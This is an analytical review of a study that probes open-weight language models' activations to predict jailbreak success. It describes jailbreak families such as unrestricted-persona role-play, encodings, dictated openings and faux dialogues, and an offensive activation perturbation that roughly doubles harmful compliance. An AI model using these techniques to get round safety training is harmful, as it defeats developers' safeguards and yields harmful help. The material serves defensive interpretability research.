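# What features in prompts jailbreak language models? The probing study by Kirch, Field and Casper

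## The question and the dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts

Developers who release a large language model as a chatbot usually train it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, but this training sometimes fails. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Users and researchers have found dozens of general ways to turn a plain request into a jailbreak, called attack methods. Some present the request as role-play, some put it into a code, and some demand an answer in an odd format.

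Researchers know much less about what happens inside the model when a jailbreak works. In November 2024, Kirch, Field and Casper asked in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* whether different attack methods succeed for the same internal reason. This version of the study covered one model. In the 2025 version, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues kept the title and the question but covered five models and expanded most of the rest.

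### Activations and probes

A model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are the model's activations. Gemma-7B-IT, the Google chat model that appears in both versions, has 28 layers, and each vector holds 3,072 numbers. The numbers are hard to interpret by eye, but researchers can recover properties of the text from them, such as whether the prompt is in French or asks for something illegal. A property that can be recovered this way is called a feature.

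A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label for each prompt from the model's activations. To train one, the researcher runs many labeled prompts through the model and records the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Geometrically, it measures how far the activation vector lies along one direction. An MLP ("multilayer perceptron") probe is a small neural network, here with one hidden layer of eight units, and it can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. For example, if jailbreaks succeeded when one of the numbers was very high or very low, but not in between, an MLP probe could find the pattern from that number while a linear probe would miss it.

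A probe can predict well from information in the activations even if the model doesn't use that information, so Kirch, Field and Casper later altered the activations directly and looked at how the answers changed.

### The universality hypothesis

Kirch and colleagues cite earlier papers that, openly or by implication, treated jailbreak features as universal across attack types. On this view, a role-play and a coded message get past safety training by producing the same change in the model's activations, however different the prompts look. In the most convenient form of this hypothesis, the change is also linear, a shift along one direction. Either claim could be true without the other. All attack methods could share a feature that no single direction captures, or each could have its own linear feature.

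If both claims were true, a general defence would be fairly simple. A developer could fit one probe on a few known attack methods to find the shared direction, then check every incoming prompt against that direction or push the activations back along it. The defence would also cover attack methods not yet invented, since they would have to work through the same feature. If instead each attack method has its own feature, a detector built on today's attacks gives little protection against new methods, and the developer has to keep adapting the defence.

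One way to test this is to train a probe on some attack methods, then try it on one left out of the training data. Success would be evidence for a shared feature, but failure wouldn't rule one out, because the feature could be too complex for the probes to detect. Kirch, Field and Casper acknowledge this, and use "universal" to mean features simple enough for current probes to detect.

### Why the last token of the prompt

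The probes predict whether a jailbreak succeeds, meaning that the model gives a harmful answer. Earlier studies had mostly looked for directions tied to refusal, to the type of attack, or to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. None of these is quite the same as success. For example, a model might refuse a request for a phishing email written in plain words but comply when the same request is placed inside a role-play. A probe for success has to distinguish these two prompts, which a good probe for harmful content would score alike because both are harmful.

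Kirch, Field and Casper record activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any of its answer, because activations recorded during the answer may reflect compliance already under way rather than its cause. In models of this kind, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token is the only prompt position whose vector can draw on the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token of its reply from this position.

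A signal at that point precedes compliance but may not cause it. Some attack methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could score well just by detecting which method produced the prompt. Kirch and colleagues listed this risk as a limitation in the 2024 version.

### From one model to five

Nathalie Kirch led the original work on an ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, with Severin Field running experiments and Stephen Casper of MIT as mentor. They posted it as a preprint in November 2024 and presented it at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. It is unclear which workshop, because ML Anthology's *Kirch, Nathalie Maria*, an author page in an online index of papers, lists it under the conference's workshops without naming one, and the paper's footer gives only the conference. A revised preprint followed in May 2025. The final version, with Constantin Weisser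 and Helen Yannakoudakis as added authors, appeared in November 2025 in the proceedings of the eighth BlackboxNLP workshop, on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language.

The 2024 version covers only one model, Gemma, and a single layer of it, chosen arbitrarily. The researchers picked Gemma because it refused potentially harmful requests more readily than other models of its size. The 2025 version adds two Llama models from Meta, Ministral-8B from Mistral and Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba, and it covers all the layers. All five are open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and are small by the standards of commercial chatbots.

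The claims also became much stronger. The 2024 version concluded that universal or linear features alone cannot fully explain jailbreaks, which still allows a shared feature to explain them in part. The 2025 version argues that different attack methods exploit distinct, non-overlapping features, and that these features also differ from model to model.

### Building the dataset

The dataset starts with 300 harmful requests from a collection that Liwei Jiang and colleagues published in 2024. Kirch, Field and Casper put every request into 36 forms, once as it stands and once for each of 35 attack methods. That makes 300 × 36 = 10,800 prompts, of which 300 are plain requests rather than jailbreak attempts. Because every request appears in every form, researchers can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the topic. They couldn't do this if, for example, all the fraud requests came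 as role-play and all the drug requests came in code.

Most of the attack methods come from a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei and colleagues, *Jailbroken*, and they fall into rough families:

- Role-play methods give the model a persona that supposedly has no rules.
- Encoding methods disguise the request, for instance by swapping letters for symbols, dropping the vowels or using a standard computer encoding.
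- Style rules constrain the answer. They may forbid apologies, dictate the opening words, or ask for a data format or an encyclopaedia article.
- Distraction methods bury the request among innocent writing tasks.
- Faux dialogues put invented exchanges, five of them in one variant, ahead of the real question.
- Optimised attacks come from a search algorithm. One appends a string of seemingly random text, a suffix, and adjusts it step by step until the model gives way.

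A few forms combine several of these.

Not all 35 look like attacks. One form invites the model to apologise and add disclaimers, the reverse of the rule against apologies. Another only tells the model to begin its answer with a greeting, and a third adds a distraction and then tells the model to ignore it. These read like controls for testing whether the key part of an attack matters, but Kirch, Field and Casper count them among the attack methods. Their list of forms also includes the plain request twice under two labels, so the number of distinct attacks may be slightly below 35. The charts of success rates show the two optimised attacks for Gemma only, and the charts for the other four models have 32 forms each.

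### Grading the answers

With more than ten thousand answers per model to grade, Kirch, Field and Casper used another language model, the HarmBench classifier. It takes the harmful request and the answer as input and outputs yes or no. Its rules exclude vague or very short answers and those that merely discuss the topic. A harmful answer with a warning attached still counts, as does computer code with errors. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that get a yes.

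The longer of the two sets of grading instructions that Kirch, Field and Casper reprint requires the answer to be in English, or easy for an English speaker to recognise. But several encoding methods ask the model to reply in code, so a model could comply fully and still count as having resisted.

As a check, Kirch and colleagues graded the answers again with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores each answer between 0 and 1. They compared the two graders' success rates for each combination of model and dataset and found a Spearman correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that both graders ranked the combinations in the same order. So the graders mostly agree about which combinations have higher success rates. The correlation is weaker evidence that they agree on individual answers, and it could be just as high if one grader were consistently more lenient. Kirch and colleagues also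 mention high agreement with human judgements, but the appendix they cite for this compares only the two automatic graders.

### How often the attacks worked

Most attacks failed on most models. The table gives the figures from the 2025 version.

| Model | All prompts | Median attack method | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 5.6% | 4% | 35% (encyclopaedia article with a title) |
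| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 4% | 40% (role-play as an unrestricted "developer mode") |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8% | 2% | 14% (dictated opening words) |
| Ministral-8B | 35.9% | 26% | over 90% (role-play as an amoral adviser) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.4% | 10% | over 60% (dictated opening words) |

Kirch, Field and Casper describe Ministral, unlike the other models, as having no explicit safety fine-tuning. "Jailbreak" is therefore a slightly odd word for a successful attack on it, since there are much weaker safeguards to bypass.

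The charts behind these figures appear to list the forms in order of success, and the plain request does surprisingly well. On every model, at least 13 other forms rank below it. On Llama-3.2-3B only three rank above it, and the top one is the version that just asks for a greeting. The 14% in the table probably belongs to that version, because the real attack with dictated opening words is in the lower half of the chart. The encoded forms cluster at the bottom, probably because models this small often cannot decode the request and so neither refuse nor help. The label "unsuccessful" therefore covers both refusals and failures to understand, and a probe that separates successes from failures may be detecting whether the model understood the request as much as whether it refused.

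### An unexplained change on Gemma

The two versions differ sharply on which attacks work on Gemma. In the 2024 version, Kirch and colleagues reported that the attack with five faux dialogues succeeded 83% of the time and the amoral-adviser role-play 66%. In the 2025 version, no attack exceeds 35%. The most successful is now the encyclopaedia article with a title, which succeeded 19% of the time in the 2024 version, and the five-dialogue attack ranks second from last among 34 forms. The median success rate is 4% in both versions.

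The sample size of one experiment in the 2024 version confirms the 83% success rate. The experiment used equal numbers of successes and failures from each attack method, including 102 prompts from the five-dialogue attack. An 83% success rate on 300 prompts leaves 51 failures, and an equal number of successes brings the total to 102. Judging by the size of the balanced test sets, Gemma's total also fell, from about 1,100 harmful answers in the 2024 data to a little under 600 in the 2025 data. The five-dialogue attack and the amoral adviser supplied roughly 450 of the earlier total, so the sharp fall in their success rates would account for most of the drop.

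The 2025 version doesn't mention the change. The five-dialogue prompts still work on Ministral, where they rank sixth of 32 forms, which suggests a cause specific to Gemma or to how its answers were processed. The grading may be responsible. The faux dialogues contain harmful answers, and a grader that received the prompt along with the reply could mistake those answers for the model's own. Some of the sample responses from unmodified Gemma in the 2024 appendix do begin with a copy of the prompt. This is a guess, and it fits the five-dialogue attack better than the amoral adviser, whose prompt contains no harmful answers. About two in five of the successful jailbreaks in the 2024 data came from these two attacks, which account for very few in the 2025 data, so the Gemma results in the two versions rest on substantially different examples of success.

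## Predicting jailbreak success, and the failure on unseen attacks

Kirch and colleagues used prompts marked as successes or failures to train probes that predict the outcome from the activations at a prompt's last token. They tested the probes on attack methods from the training data, and then on held-out attacks, which use methods excluded from that data.

### Three kinds of probe

The linear probe is a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier:

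probability of success = sigmoid(w·x + w₀)

Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of learned weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the activations, and w₀ is a learned constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the total z = w·x + w₀ into a number between 0 and 1. The probe predicts success when this number is above 0.5, which happens when z is positive.

The weights set the direction along which the probe compares prompts, and w₀ sets the threshold between predicted failures and predicted successes. The threshold may be wrong for a new kind of prompt even if the direction is still right.

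The MLP probe computes eight weighted sums instead of one, replaces any negative sum with zero, and combines the results into a final weighted sum, which it converts to a probability in the same way. If it kept the negative sums, the calculation would reduce to a single weighted sum and the probe would be linear. For the 2024 version, Kirch and colleagues tried MLP probes of different complexity, and this small one worked best.

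The 2025 version adds a transformer probe, a small network with the same type of architecture as language models. It turns the activation vector into a sequence of eight vectors and passes them through two attention layers, which update each vector using information from the others.

### Balanced data and averaged layers

Most jailbreak attempts fail, so a probe could score well by always predicting failure. On Gemma in the 2025 data, it would be right 94% of the time. To prevent this, Kirch and colleagues used equal numbers of successes and failures, so that guessing at random or always giving the same answer would score 50% on average. They trained each probe on a random 80% of the balanced data and tested it on the other 20%, with every attack method in both parts. The test sets range from 197 prompts for Llama-3.2-3B to 1,138 for Ministral, because balancing leaves less data for models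 with few successful jailbreaks.

Neither version mentions using different requests in the training and test data. The same request for a phishing email could therefore appear as role-play in the training data and in code in the test data, and a probe might do slightly better by learning which requests the model tends to answer.

The 2024 version used a single layer, layer 17. For the 2025 version, Kirch and colleagues trained separate probes on each layer, and also "multilayer" probes on the average of all the layers. For Gemma, this means averaging 28 vectors into one of the same length. The main results come from the multilayer probes.

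### Accuracy on known attacks

| Model (2025 version) | Linear | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Ministral-8B | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81% | 81% | 79% |

The activations clearly contain information about the outcome before the model has written a word. Single-layer probes also did slightly better at deeper layers.

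The nonlinear probes have almost no advantage over the linear probe, which matches or beats the MLP probe on every model and trails the transformer probe only on Llama-3.1, by one point. The differences are mostly too small to rank the probes. On Gemma, for instance, the 95% confidence interval is 72% to 83% for the linear probe and 69% to 80% for the MLP probe. In the 2024 version, the linear probe led by more, with 93% against 87%. If jailbreak success depended on a pattern that no single direction could capture, the nonlinear probes should have done better.

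In the 2024 results, the two probes also made different kinds of errors. Out of 440 test prompts, the linear probe wrongly predicted success 20 times and missed 13 successes. The MLP probe missed only 5 successes but wrongly predicted success 53 times. This imbalance suggests that the MLP probe's threshold for predicting success was too low, and a higher one might have closed part of the gap between the two probes.

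### Success or attack method?

A probe could score well just by detecting which attack method produced a prompt, and the activations do contain that information. In the 2024 version, Kirch and colleagues took nine of the more successful attack methods and subtracted the activations for each plain request from those for its jailbreak version. They plotted the differences with t-SNE, which arranges long vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. The points clustered by attack method. In a second map, prompts from a different collection clustered mostly by whether they were harmful or harmless, and plain or adversarial.

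Kirch and colleagues took the clusters as a sign that the attacks may work through distinct mechanisms. The clusters are weak evidence for this, because the last token's vector draws on the whole prompt. A role-play and a string of code would probably produce different vectors whatever makes them succeed. In every cluster, the successful prompts could still lie slightly further along the same direction than the failed ones, and a two-dimensional plot of 3,072-dimensional vectors could easily fail to show it.

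Balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset doesn't balance them within each attack method, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the method alone. On Gemma in the 2024 data, the attack with five faux dialogues produced about 249 successes and 51 failures. The balanced data could include all the successes but only about one in nine of the failures. If Kirch and colleagues drew the failures at random, only about six from this attack remained alongside its 249 successes, and a probe could classify nearly all of these prompts correctly by recognising the format.

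By the same estimate, a rule that predicts success for the nine methods with success rates of about 10% or more, and failure for the other methods, would be right about 78% of the time. The probes reached 87% and 93%, so they picked up something beyond this rule, perhaps including which requests Gemma tends to answer. But the attack method alone could account for most of their lead over chance. The attack method may also help explain why the linear probe's accuracy on Gemma fell from 93% to 77% between the versions, since the five-dialogue attack and the amoral-adviser role-play had almost stopped working in the 2025 data. Another possible cause is the change from one layer to an average of all layers.

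Comparing a probe with such a rule would show how much the probe adds. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. Their classifier, trained on a model's internal signals to predict jailbreak success, clearly beat a baseline that had access to each attack family's success rate. Kirch and colleagues instead pointed to their perturbation experiments. They argued that the MLP probes must have captured relevant features because changes based on the probes altered the model's behaviour.

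### The held-out test

If a probe has learned to recognise particular attack methods, it should do badly on one it has never seen. In the 2024 version, Kirch and colleagues tested this with the nine attack methods that succeeded at least about 10% of the time on Gemma. They held out each one in turn and trained probes on all the other methods.

In the revised preprint of May 2025, Kirch and colleagues used only the ten most successful attack methods on each model. Each probe therefore trained on nine methods, whereas the 2024 probes had trained on more than thirty. This makes the test harder, because a probe has fewer examples from which to learn what different attacks have in common.

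The table gives the mean accuracy on held-out attacks.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT (2024 version) | 64% | 59% | not tested |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral-8B | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41% | 51% | 48% |

Averaged over the five models in the 2025 version, each kind of probe scores between 57% and 61% on unseen attacks, compared with 81% to 83% on known ones. The 300 underlying requests are the same throughout, so unfamiliar topics cannot explain much of the drop. Individual scores vary widely. On Llama-3.1, the linear probe exceeds 80% in about a third of the tests, and on several models, scores fall below 50% for some held-out attacks.

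Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreak methods exploit different, nonlinear features. Poor transfer is evidence that the features are different, but not that they are nonlinear. If each of ten attacks worked through its own linear feature, a probe trained on nine of them would still fail on the tenth. If the attacks shared a nonlinear feature, the MLP probes should have transferred better than the linear ones. They did on Gemma and Qwen in the 2025 data, but transferred worse on the other three models and on Gemma in 2024.

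### Was 50% the right baseline?

For the 2024 version, Kirch and colleagues balanced the held-out test sets, which contain between 62 and 202 prompts each, so a probe that scores 50% on them has done no better than chance.

The 2025 test sets were probably not balanced. The chart lists 300 prompts for nearly every test on every model, the same as the number of requests, so the tests seem to include every prompt made with the held-out attack. On Llama-3.2-3B, where no attack succeeds more than 14% of the time, a balanced set could contain at most 42 successes and 42 failures, unless Kirch and colleagues used some prompts more than once. On Gemma, only five of the 35 methods exceeded 10% by the count in the May 2025 preprint, so balanced sets would again be small. This is an inference from the sample sizes, since Kirch and colleagues don't explain in the 2025 version how they composed these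 test sets.

If it is right, the 50% baseline is misleading. If an attack succeeds on 42 of 300 prompts (14%), a probe that always predicts failure would be right on the other 258 and score 86% without having learned anything. On Llama-3.2-3B, this constant prediction would score at least 86% on every held-out attack, far above the linear probe's average of 64%. It would also meet Kirch and colleagues' 80% standard for a high-performing probe, so a high score on that model needn't mean that what a probe learned transferred to the unseen attack.

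The problem is reversed on Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as an exception because its probes transfer better. Two attacks succeed on it more than 90% of the time, so a probe that always predicted success would score over 90% on those attacks. Ministral's probes may do better partly because they tend to predict success, which is often correct for this model.

The chart also has eleven rows for each model, although there are only ten attacks. The extra row lists 600 prompts, which is a fifth of the 3,000 produced by applying ten attacks to 300 requests, so it probably shows a probe tested with no attack held out. The reported shares of probes above 80% are all multiples of one eleventh, so they seem to include this row. If the means also include it, the true averages for held-out attacks could be a few points lower or higher than those in the table.

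### A missing signal or a misplaced threshold?

The comparison with a constant prediction shows that the probes often did badly, but not why. The direction a probe learned may be unrelated to success on the new attack. Or the direction may still separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, but with the threshold in the wrong place. Because activations differ so much between attack methods, a new method could raise or lower all its prompts' scores together.

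A probe can separate successful prompts from failures perfectly and still have low accuracy if the threshold is poorly chosen. Suppose a probe scores all 42 successful prompts in the example above 0.8 and all 258 failures below 0.8, but scores half of the failures above 0.5. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it correctly classifies the 42 successes and 129 of the failures, for an accuracy of 57%. A threshold of 0.8 would raise its accuracy to 100%.

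A measure of how well the probe ranks successes above failures would distinguish these cases. The usual one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It doesn't depend on the threshold or on the share of successes in the test set. The AUROC would be 1 in the example above and about 0.5 for a probe that assigned scores at random. A value well below 0.5 would mean that the probe tends to rank failures above successes. Kirch and colleagues report only accuracy for the held-out attacks, so their results don't show which case applies.

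Thresholds do shift in practice. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that distinguish jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. They set one linear probe's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection, but on real users' prompts it wrongly flagged about 20%. They also found that, at a fixed threshold, a detector with a high AUROC can miss most of the prompts from one attack family. A high AUROC on held-out attacks would be good evidence of a shared feature, but it wouldn't by itself make the probe a usable detector.

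Luo and colleagues measured ranking on unseen attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.875 on attack families that they had left out of its training. All of these attacks wrapped the request in a template, and they don't claim that the result would extend to very different attacks. But the result shows that at least some information about success can carry over from one family to another on a model where the linear probe of Kirch and colleagues averaged 62% accuracy.

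This objection applies less to the 2024 results, because their test sets are balanced and a probe that puts every prompt on the same side of a misplaced threshold still scores 50%. Some of the 2024 scores were below 50%, which a misplaced threshold can't explain if the probe still ranks successes above failures. Those probes may have learned a direction that ranks failures above successes on the new attack, or the low scores may be partly chance, since the smallest test set has only 62 prompts and a standard error of about six percentage points.

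### Transfer between layers

Kirch and colleagues' other evidence for nonlinear features, in the 2025 version, comes from training a probe on one layer and testing it on each of the others. This is possible because the vectors have the same number of dimensions at every layer. Probes transferred well to nearby layers and worse to distant ones. They also transferred better to layers after their own than to layers before it.

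Here the MLP probes have a higher mean accuracy across pairs of layers than the linear probes on all five models, but by no more than three percentage points. On Ministral, the MLP probes average 67.6% and the linear probes 66.5%. The difference looks much larger in the share of pairs that exceed 80% accuracy, which on Ministral is 32.6% for MLP probes and 16.6% for linear ones. On Llama-3.1 the shares are 12.4% and 6.8%. Gemma has no such pairs for either kind of probe, and Qwen has almost none.

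A fixed cut-off can make a small difference look big. If many of the linear probes scored 79%, an improvement of two points would take them all over the cut-off. The MLP probes may also have done better on some pairs of layers and worse on others. Kirch and colleagues conclude that the MLP probes capture more complex features, distributed across layers. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the transformer probes, which are also nonlinear, had a lower mean than the linear probes on every model except Qwen. Transfer between layers is also not direct evidence about whether different attacks share a feature.

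### How far the evidence supports distinct features

Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that a shared feature may be too complex for these probes to detect, but the probes could also have missed a simple one. During training, the attack method strongly predicted success, so a probe could reach high accuracy by relying on the method and not using a weaker signal common to all attacks. It would then fail on a new method even though the common signal was still there. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures from each attack method would remove most of the advantage of relying on the method, but neither version of the paper describes such a test.

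The 2025 version claims that the features are "non-overlapping", which goes further than the evidence. In the balanced tests of 2024, the linear probes averaged 64% on held-out attacks, across more than a thousand test prompts. That is too low for a reliable detector, but well above the roughly 50% expected by chance if the attacks had nothing in common.

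## Using the probes to change the model's behaviour

A probe that predicts jailbreak success may only have learned to recognise an attack method such as role-play. Pushing the activations in the direction it detects might then make the model answer in character without making it more willing to help with fraud. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly. Seven ways of choosing how to push the activations, including using the probe's weights and the gradient of its score, changed the model's outputs but didn't consistently make more answers correct, although the tests were small.

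To test for causation, Kirch and colleagues changed the model's activations while it was running and counted how often it then complied with harmful requests. These changes, called perturbations, are defensive if they are meant to reduce harmful compliance and offensive if they are meant to raise it. Testing both matters because a perturbation that merely damaged the model could also reduce harmful compliance, but reversing it would be unlikely to raise compliance.

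### The linear method

A linear probe's output rises fastest along its weight vector w, so the defensive perturbation moves each activation vector h the opposite way:

h′ = h − αw

In the 2025 version, Kirch and colleagues apply this change in the model's middle layer each time the model produces a new token. They apply it to every token of the prompt and of the answer so far. Because the strength α is fixed, every token gets the same change, even if the probe already gives it a very low score.

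### The MLP method

An MLP probe has no single weight vector, so the best way to lower its output depends on the current activations. Kirch and colleagues therefore use the probe's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would alter the output most. For each token, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the probe's output p, before its conversion to a probability. A positive p predicts a successful jailbreak and a negative p predicts a failure.
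2. Set a target for p.
3. Move the activations a small step in the direction that most reduces the squared distance between p and the target.
4. Repeat the step, so that p approaches the target.

In the 2024 version, the defensive target for a token is min(−c, p − c), where p is the probe's output for that token and c is a positive number. Suppose c is 2. If the output is 3, the target is the smaller of −2 and 1, which is −2, so the output has to move five units to reach the side that predicts failure. If the output is −4, it is already on that side, and the target is the smaller of −2 and −6, which is −6, so it moves two units further. The offensive target works the same way in the opposite direction.

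The 2025 version appears to contain a sign error in the formula for the defensive target, which Kirch and colleagues write as min(t, p − t), with t negative. With t = −2, an output of p = 3 becomes −2, but an output of p = −4 also becomes −2, which moves it towards predicted success. They presumably meant p + t. The error is probably only in the text, since the defence worked well on several models.

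*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) extends this gradient-based method to several attributes at once, such as different conversational tones.

### Results on five models

For the 2025 version, Kirch and colleagues tested the perturbations on 100 harmful requests with no attack method applied. They used the multilayer probes and graded the answers with the HarmBench classifier, as before. They chose perturbation settings that kept each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, close to its original level. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model for safety with one pass through the probes' training data.

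The table shows the percentage of requests with which each model complied.

| Change to the model | Gemma | Llama-3.1 | Llama-3.2 | Ministral | Qwen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, offensive | 53 | 39 | 39 | 54 | 20 | 41.0 |
| Linear, offensive | 34 | 17 | 20 | 54 | 14 | 27.8 |
| None | 21 | 11 | 14 | 45 | 14 | 21.0 |
| Linear, defensive | 13 | 11 | 13 | 25 | 14 | 15.2 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 22 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 11.8 |
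| MLP, defensive | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 4.8 |

On average, the MLP method roughly doubles harmful compliance in one direction and cuts it by more than three quarters in the other. This is good evidence that the MLP probes found directions that affect compliance. Disruption to the models alone would not easily explain why opposite perturbations have opposite effects.

The effect of each defence varies widely between models. The MLP defence takes Gemma from 21% to 0% and Ministral from 45% to 1%, but Qwen only from 14% to 12%. With 100 requests, a change of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The linear defence makes almost no difference on three of the five models, and most of its average effect comes from Ministral.

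More than half of the MLP defence's average lead over fine-tuning comes from Gemma, where fine-tuning had no effect. On Llama-3.1, fine-tuning did better than the MLP defence, with 4% against 9%. The fine-tuning was also only one pass through a fairly small dataset, which is a weak form of safety training, and Kirch and colleagues present it as a simple baseline.

Kirch and colleagues' conclusion that the effect comes from features of the prompt is less certain. They trained the probes on the prompt's last token, but the perturbation also changes the tokens of the answer, so it could work partly by altering how the model continues an answer it has already begun. Perturbing only the prompt's last token would be a more direct test of the feature the probe detects.

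### The claim to beat 34 of 35 attacks

In the 2024 version, the MLP method had a larger lead over the linear method. Without either method, Gemma complied with 17% of harmful requests. The MLP method raised this to 74% or lowered it to 6%, while the linear method raised it to 26% or lowered it to 12%.

Kirch and colleagues concluded that the MLP perturbation jailbreaks Gemma more reliably than 34 of the 35 attack methods in the training data. Only the attack with five faux dialogues had a higher success rate, at 83% compared with 74% for the perturbation. But the perturbation's rate comes from plain requests in a separate test, while the attacks' rates come from the training dataset. Most of the attacks also barely work on Gemma. By the same standard, unmodified Gemma would beat 28 of the 35 methods, because it complied with 17% of the test requests, a higher rate than theirs. The comparison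 with the second-best attack, which the perturbation also beat, is more informative because that attack succeeded 66% of the time.

The 2025 results don't support a similar claim for all five models. The strongest ordinary jailbreak for each model succeeds 49.4% of the time on average, compared with 41.0% for the MLP perturbation. Kirch and colleagues still call the MLP perturbations the best attacks of any method tested in their caption to the chart of these results. The perturbation clearly beats the strongest jailbreak on Gemma and Llama-3.2, but falls far short on Ministral and Qwen. The 49.4% also appears to be an average of success rates from the training data, so this comparison too mixes two sets of requests.

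### Do the results show nonlinear features?

Kirch and colleagues infer from the MLP method's better results that the features behind jailbreak success are nonlinear. This is their strongest argument, because the linear probes predicted success about as well as the MLP probes. But their other experiments give mixed evidence.

The transformer probes are also nonlinear, and their perturbations use the same gradient method. On average, these perturbations raised harmful compliance to 24.4%, less than the linear method did, and lowered it to 12.8%, only slightly further than the linear method did. So using a nonlinear probe is not enough to produce a large effect.

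With single-layer probes, the order reverses. Kirch and colleagues trained probes on each model's middle layer and applied the perturbations at the same layer.

| Mean harmful compliance | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| No change | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Defensive | 13.2% | 16.2% |

The offensive MLP perturbation is meant to increase harmful compliance, but it has almost no effect on average, and on Qwen it reduces compliance from 14% to 3%. The linear defence beats the MLP defence on every model except Gemma, where it is one point behind.

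Kirch and colleagues describe the single-layer probes as less robust, and they ran this test without the MMLU constraint, requiring only coherent answers. Some of the linear perturbations may therefore have been strong enough to damage general abilities, but the MLP method was also tested without the constraint. In one respect this test is fairer than the main experiment, because each probe guides changes to the layer it was trained on. The main experiment used probes trained on an average of all the layers to guide changes to just one.

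The single-layer probes are not the whole explanation, however, because the 2024 probes also used a single layer, with the perturbation one layer earlier, and the MLP method still performed by far the best on Gemma.

The MLP method's advantage is more consistent across layers in defence than in attack. Kirch and colleagues also used the multilayer probes at an early and a late layer, again without the MMLU constraint. The MLP defence reduced mean harmful compliance to 4.6% and 5.4% respectively, compared with 10.4% and 13.6% for the linear defence. In the offensive tests, the linear method produced higher compliance at the early layer (32.6% to 29.4%), and the MLP method did at the late layer (24.8% to 21.8%). The MLP defence did little for Llama-3.1, whose compliance was 12%, 9% and 12% at the three depths, compared with 11% without intervention.

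### A weak linear baseline

Even where the MLP method outperforms the linear one, the reason may be that w is a poor direction to push along. Training chooses a probe's weights to separate successes from failures, which can require putting weight on numbers unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose one number in the activations carries the signal plus some noise, and another carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise. Pushing along the probe's weights then changes both numbers, although only the first differs on average between successes and failures.

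Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with directions for changing behaviour in three models. They tested a range of directions, from one that separates two groups of examples well to the difference between the groups' average activations. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for changing behaviour were closer to the difference between averages than those that worked best for detection. They computed their directions with a formula instead of training probes, so the result may not apply exactly to the logistic regressions of Kirch and colleagues.

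In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) used trained linear probes and restricted the probes' weights to directions that the rest of the model is sensitive to. The restriction improved steering (controlling the model's output through its activations) by 17% to 118% on four models, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A linear method can therefore improve a lot while staying linear. Kirch and colleagues compared the MLP method only with pushes along w, so they showed that it beats one linear method, and probably not the best one.

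### Fixed and adaptive pushes

Besides being nonlinear, the MLP method adapts its push to each token, while the linear method pushes every token equally. Kirch and colleagues didn't test how much of the gap this difference explains, so what follows is analysis supported by results from other studies.

The intervention strength needed can vary greatly between tokens. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports the strengths needed to move a linear probe's output to an extreme target. The median was between about 4 and 12, depending on the dataset and direction, but the largest was 249. A fixed strength would be too weak for some inputs and stronger than necessary for others.

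Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, isolated this difference by using the same direction, taken from a logistic regression, for both fixed and adaptive pushes. Their adaptive methods changed only tokens on the wrong side of the probe's threshold. On two models instructed to be dishonest or dismissive, both kinds of push restored much of the honesty or compassion, but the adaptive ones did less damage to general capabilities.

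Kirch and colleagues limited the perturbations in their main experiment by their effect on MMLU scores, so a method that does less damage could perturb the model more strongly before reaching that limit, and have a larger effect. The scores fit this explanation, since the MLP perturbations changed no model's score by more than 0.1 points, while the linear ones lowered scores by up to a full point. The MLP method also had 24 combinations of settings to choose from in each direction, while the linear method had five strengths.

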